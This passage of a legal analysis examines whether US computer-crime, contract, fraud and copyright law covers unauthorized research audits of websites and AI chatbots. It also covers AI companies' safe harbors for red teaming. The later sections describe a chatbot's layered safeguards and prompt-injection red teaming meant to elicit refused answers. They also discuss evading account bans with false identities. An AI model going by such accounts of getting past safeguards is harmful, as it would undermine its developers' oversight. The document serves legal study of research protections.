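McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling as a better precedent than the one it replaced. But the ruling helps people who build research tools more than people who use them. Researchers who give volunteers a browser extension to record what they see are in a position similar to Perplexity's, because they supply a tool that others use. An auditor who runs a bot through their own sock puppet accounts is the user, and so is the one accessing the site. The court also noted that Amazon may still regulate its users through its terms of service.

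### Breach of contract

hiQ won its argument about the CFAA and still lost the case. In November 2022 a trial judge, Edward Chen, found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping, and that contractors working for it had set up false profiles. The next month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it and agreed to stop scraping the site. An academic audit is much smaller than hiQ's business, but the conduct that breached the contract was the same.

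Later rulings have favored people who scrape public pages. Meta sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, for collecting public information from Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 Chen ruled that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping by someone who was not logged in, and Meta dropped the case. That ruling would help Sandvig and Karahalios, whose sock puppets needed no accounts on the property sites, but not Wilson and Mislove, who did need accounts for their study.

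X, formerly Twitter, also sued Bright Data, and lost for a different reason. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed its claims, though he let X seek permission to amend them. He held that copyright law overrode X's ban on scraping. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) explains that federal copyright law can displace a state-law claim that is equivalent to a copyright claim or that conflicts with the purposes of copyright law. Alsup relied on the second ground. X's users own most of what they post, and he thought X was using its terms to create a private copyright system over material it did not own.

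Other courts may not follow Alsup. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* acknowledges that many have held that contract claims are not equivalent to copyright claims. Alsup's reasoning is also of little use to someone with a fake account, because copyright law is unlikely to override a ban on false names, which has nothing to do with copying.

An auditor who has clearly broken a contract may still be able to limit the damages. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, scraped posts on X to study hate speech. X sued, claiming that the research had driven away advertisers and cost it millions of dollars. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024), in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. To get compensation for damaging publicity, a company normally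 has to sue for defamation and prove that the statements were false, which X had not tried to do.

X appealed, arguing that its suit was a "vanilla breach of contract" claim for economic losses, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that one judge questioned the claim for damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. As of early December, the court had not ruled. A ruling against X would protect auditors from the largest claims, which are for business a company loses when customers read the findings and leave. It might not protect them from claims for costs the audit itself causes the company, such as staff time spent removing fake accounts.

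Even a suit that fails can deter research. The ACLU cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers in which respondents reported that more than 100 studies of X had been cancelled, stalled or redirected. Over half of those interviewed said they feared X would sue them.

### Trespass and fraud

Companies sometimes add a claim for trespass to chattels. In California, the company has to show that the defendant damaged its computers or interfered with how they work. X made this claim against Bright Data, and Alsup dismissed it along with the others. The claim is even less likely to succeed against an auditor running a few hundred sock puppets that browse at human speed, but it is a more serious risk for one who sends millions of automated requests.

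A wire fraud prosecution is less likely than a contract suit, but it can lead to up to 20 years in prison. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through a significant lie. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler warned that researchers have had little guidance on anti-fraud laws, even though sock puppets and many other common methods involve deception. The 2022 charging policy covers only the CFAA, so it does not restrict wire fraud charges.

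Most auditors' best defence is that they are not after money or property. They use free accounts to see how a site treats its users, and they don't take anything the owner could sell. The defence is weaker if an auditor lies to get a paid service or confidential business data. Wilson and Mislove had promised to pay any fees, which would make it harder to portray them as cheats. But the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that prosecutors don't have to prove that a defendant meant to cause the victim a financial loss, so paying the full price may not be a complete defence.

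### Losing the account

A company can end an audit that depends on accounts by disabling them, without going to court. The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, gave volunteers a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook threatened legal action, and in August 2021 it disabled the accounts of the researchers, including Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. It cited as the reason a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to the ACLU, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not stop it from "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest".

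The FTC's letter removed Facebook's excuse, but it did not require the company to restore the accounts. A researcher is also unlikely to get an account back by suing, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many claims about what they choose to publish or remove. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied it to a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had breached their agreement by cancelling the site's Facebook account. The court upheld the dismissal because Meta had acted as a publisher, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*.

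## Does the case protect people who test AI models without permission?

*Sandvig* is a good defence against a hacking charge for someone who tests a chatbot through their own account and does nothing worse than break its terms of service. It is a weaker defence for someone who returns after a ban, and it is unclear how it applies to prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards. It also does not stop a company from closing a tester's account, which is partly why people who test AI models have asked the companies for promises of protection.

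### A bias test on a paid account

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot that employers use to sort job applications treats applicants differently by race. She pays for an account in her own name and writes 400 applications for an accounting job. She submits each one twice, once under a name most readers would take to be white and once under a name they would take to be Black, and asks for a score out of ten. The applications with white-sounding names average 7.4 and those with Black-sounding names average 7.0. A chatbot may score the same text differently each time, so she runs the whole set again with the names unchanged. If the averages move by only 0.05, the gap of 0.4 is unlikely to be due to chance.

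This is also paired testing, but the fictitious people appear in the prompts. The company's terms forbid automated queries and any testing without its consent, so the researcher has broken both rules.

Under Bates's 2020 ruling she has not committed a crime, because she logs in to her own account with the password she set up. Wilson and Mislove were in much the same position, though her case is slightly easier because she has told the company who she is. *Van Buren* supports the same conclusion, because she is allowed to question the chatbot and her reason for doing so does not matter. *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that "there is no CFAA violation" if everything a researcher reaches is either public or open to credentials issued to that researcher.

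Another clause of the CFAA punishes people who send code or commands to a computer and intentionally damage it. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) considers a paying user of an image-recognition service who can only send queries and read the answers. It concludes that queries that trick the system into a wrong answer probably do no damage in the legal sense, because they don't corrupt or delete anything. A bias test is safer still, because it doesn't try to trick the system.

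A researcher who tests an AI model without permission has one disadvantage that Sandvig and Karahalios did not. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that prominent AI models require accounts and that the public cannot see their outputs. The rulings that protect scraping of public pages are therefore little use to her. The company can sue her for breach of contract and close the account she depends on.

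### Coming back after a ban

Suppose the company then closes her account and she opens another with a different email address. *Sandvig* does not settle whether this is a crime, because Bates left open what happens once a company has told someone to stop.

It helps her case that the sign-up page is still open to anyone and that she uses the new account with its own valid password. But the company has decided to exclude her in particular and has used technical means to enforce that decision. This resembles *Power Ventures*, where Facebook had sent a letter and blocked some IP addresses. If the company also sends her a clear cease-and-desist letter, the Justice Department's charging policy no longer helps her.

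One later ruling is more favorable to testers. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Court Rules Cease-and-Desist Letter Insufficient to Revoke Authorization for CFAA Claim* (2024), a federal court in California held that the cosmetics company L'Occitane could not revoke access to a public website with no technological barriers just by sending a letter. But a chatbot that requires a login has such a barrier, so a court could easily decide that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

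Her protection probably depends largely on what the company told her and how she got back in. A message telling her not to use the service again is stronger evidence that she knew she was unwelcome than an automatic notice about unusual activity. Longpre and colleagues reported that people whose accounts were suspended could face blanket bans on their credit cards and email addresses. If she evades such a ban with a false name and someone else's card, she gets past an identity check, which is close to what Bates meant by bypassing an authentication gate. She has also lied to obtain a service, which brings in fraud law. After a clear ban, she should not count on *Sandvig* to protect her.

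### Is a model's refusal a gate?

In the last version of the example, the researcher's original account is in good standing, but she writes prompts meant to make the chatbot answer requests its developer wants it to refuse. This is a common form of red teaming, or testing a system by acting as an adversary would.

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar give the fullest analysis in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 paper on prompt injection, by which they mean inputs that make a model behave in ways its designer did not intend. In the typical chatbot they describe, a filter checks the user's prompt, the system adds hidden instructions from the developer, the model writes an answer, and a second filter checks the answer. They ask whether getting past these safeguards counts as exceeding authorized access.

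They think liability is almost certain for someone with no right to use the chatbot at all, but call the answer "far less clear" for someone who already has an account. Under *Van Buren*, liability depends on whether a user obtains information from areas of a computer that are closed to them, such as files, folders and databases, but it is hard to say what counts as an area of a language model.

Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for two readings of the law. Some passages suggest that, to break the law, a person has to enter a forbidden area. The researcher would then probably be safe, because she only types into a box she is allowed to use. They compare her to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other passages refer only to obtaining information that is "off limits", which does not require entry. A court could then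 decide that a safety filter puts information off limits. They consider this second reading plausible but not definitive.

The answer is clearer under Bates's test, although Albert and colleagues do not cite him. A researcher who gets past an ordinary refusal has not bypassed an authentication gate in his sense, because such a gate checks who the user is, and the model would refuse the same request from anyone. That would change if the company reserved some answers for customers whose identity it had verified, and she obtained them without going through the check.

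Relying on that test here is open to a serious objection. Prompt injection is often compared to SQL injection, which means entering database commands into an input such as a web form so that the site runs them. Kerr, who devised the test, has argued that SQL injection is unauthorized and illegal. The comparison is strongest when a prompt extracts stored private information, such as other people's data, and much weaker when the model writes a new paragraph that was never in a restricted file.

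Albert and colleagues also suggest that treating a language model as a powerful database, with no separate areas, would widen liability. It seems more likely to narrow it, because if the user is allowed into the only area, the gate is up in *Van Buren*'s terms.

Three of the four people who wrote the 2020 paper also wrote this one, and they were more confident in 2020. They thought then that, on a narrow reading of the CFAA, a user who tricks a model does not bypass any access barrier. The Supreme Court later adopted a narrow reading, but its language about areas raised a new difficulty. Kilovaty's *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) likewise argued that some forms of prompt injection may violate federal law.

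The researcher's good intentions would not be a defence, because the Access Provision does not require an intent to harm. She could also be liable under the damage clause if her prompts disrupted the service or corrupted the model for other users. Obtaining information, even if it is confidential, does not normally count as damage.

She might have a First Amendment argument. Albert and colleagues suggest that punishing someone for a sentence in plain English could restrict protected speech, so a court should read the law more narrowly. Bates used the same principle, constitutional avoidance, in 2020. But Albert and colleagues acknowledge that a court might treat a prompt as functional, like computer code, and give it less protection.

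When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use. OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss the newspaper's case, not making a CFAA claim, but the accusation would worry a researcher who had used similar prompts.

### The copyright question

Researchers also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years, and in 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one covering research into bias in generative AI.

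The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice. The office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. It also doubted that many of the methods they described bypassed an access control. Researchers can therefore cite the refusal as some support for arguing that they never needed an exemption, but it does not help them with account bans or breach-of-contract claims.

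### Who cites *Sandvig*, and for what?

The case appears by name mainly in work on auditing websites and on the law of research. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), whose paper on fraud law also covers attacks on AI models, cite both of Bates's opinions. They use the 2018 opinion to show that researchers have a First Amendment interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities" and in scraping, and the 2020 opinion to show that the CFAA did not reach the plaintiffs' plans. They also note that the government's old charging policy did not defeat the suit, because the policy was not binding. The First Amendment findings are less secure than the citation may suggest, since Bates made them early in the case and never gave a final ruling on them.

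Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, discuss a lecture Sandvig gave in 2021. Sandvig thought the ruling was too narrow because companies could still threaten researchers with lawsuits that would be too expensive to win. He wanted a positive right to audit that terms of service could not take away. Urman and colleagues say the ruling established that researchers cannot be pursued for such audits. This overstates the ruling, which dealt only with criminal liability under one law.

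A ban in a company's terms is poor evidence of what the company wants. A representative of one large platform told some researchers that the platform did not object to their scraping, but kept the ban to stop competitors. Another platform gave one of the researchers permission to collect data, then followed its lawyers' advice and refused to confirm the permission to a journal.

The main proposal on AI testing, by Longpre and colleagues, starts from the same problem as *Sandvig*, that a company's terms forbid the research needed to check its product. It does not cite the case, however, and builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), which proposed legal protection for researchers and journalists who study social media.

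### Two promises from AI companies

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors published a proposal asking AI companies for two safe harbors. A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects researchers who keep to stated conditions.

The legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as "authorized" under the CFAA, waive any terms of service that forbade it, and make no claim under the DMCA. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

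The most important question is whether access was authorized. Bates had to decide whether breaking a website's terms made a visit unauthorized, but that question doesn't arise when a company consents in advance. Longpre and colleagues describe the promise as protection from civil liability only. The promise should also make a prosecution under the Access Provision harder, because the government has to prove that access was unauthorized. It would not excuse someone who generated illegal images.

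Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. It would have research proposals reviewed independently, let researchers appeal against suspensions, and restore accounts it had wrongly closed. This goes further than what the *Sandvig* plaintiffs asked for, since they accepted that a website might delete their accounts.

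In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid disrupting the service, stop if they came across other people's data, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details of each flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies as they stood in early 2024:

| Company | Legal protection for researchers | Reasons given for enforcement | Appeal |
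|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | No | Yes |
| Google | None | In general terms | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's sole discretion | No | No |
| Inflection | None | In general terms | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws, at the company's sole discretion | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No safe harbor, but stress testing allowed if harmful outputs were reported | No | No |

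"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. It withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, but it does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation, and lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars. These reports are reasonable evidence that suspensions happen, but they don't show how often. The paper's wider account of researchers' fears comes from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, and the co-authors acknowledge that this sample left out anyone too worried to start such research.

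More than 350 other researchers and experts signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Albert and colleagues. In January 2024, before publication, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities were covered.

The comparison covered GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models have changed since then, and the policies may have too, but the emphasis on security remains. On its page for outside researchers, OpenAI invites them to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". If a chatbot scores Black and white applicants differently, that does not clearly fit any of these categories.

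The Justice Department's policy for good-faith security researchers has the same gap. A researcher who tries to defeat a model's safeguards has a better claim to be testing security than one who checks it for racial bias, even though the bias test is less likely to break the CFAA. In a June 2024 policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research, but not yet AI safety research.

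### Would a safe harbor protect the wrong people?

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose it.

This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor, because a lawsuit comes after the event. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company cannot wait for the results before deciding whether to suspend a suspicious user who may still be doing harm. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers register their plans in advance, giving their institution, topics and timetable. If the company's monitors flagged an account, staff could compare its activity with the registered plan. They could still suspend it, but would have to explain why and allow an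 appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. A dishonest user could still get through, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off needs more evidence. The scheme might also exclude freelance journalists and artists such as Southen, who have no university affiliation.

Good faith is also hard to judge. HackerOne, which runs programmes for security researchers on behalf of other organisations, tells researchers and organisations to refer to common best practices in security research if they disagree. Those practices do not transfer easily to a bias test. Keeping a software flaw secret for 90 days gives the company time to fix it before criminals learn of it, but nobody can exploit a gap in job scores in the same way. Delaying publication of a biased result would mostly help the company, while applicants continued to receive unfair scores.

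The most damaging objection is that a company's promise gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides who qualifies. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues argued that the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that companies not have this power. They proposed that universities, non-profits or a government research programme decide who gets access. They acknowledged that this could fail if a company chose only a few partners and left out its critics.

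### HackerOne's version

HackerOne (2026) announced a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January 2026. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim. CyberScoop reported that the text covers AI safety and other work on unintended behaviour, and that HackerOne meant it to build on the Justice Department's 2022 policy.

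The announced commitments cover most of the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but they do not include keeping a researcher's account open. They also apply only to AI systems that the organisation making them owns or controls. If a recruitment firm adopts the commitments but its screening tool runs on another company's model, the firm's promise does not bind that company.

HackerOne's announcement did not name any organisation that had adopted the safe harbor. It listed Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and the US Department of Defense as customers, but being a customer does not commit an organisation to the safe harbor. A researcher has to check whether a system's owner has adopted it.

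### Evaluators the companies choose

Longpre and colleagues noted that some AI companies also invited outsiders to test models before release, or gave approved researchers deeper access to released ones. They welcomed these schemes but thought them a poor substitute for independent research. Companies often did not notify applicants they had rejected, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application.

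Evaluators of this kind do not need *Sandvig*, because they have permission. They may also be able to study things that auditors with paid accounts cannot, such as a model that is not yet on sale. But the company decides who gets permission, which is why the *Sandvig* plaintiffs did not want their research to depend on it.
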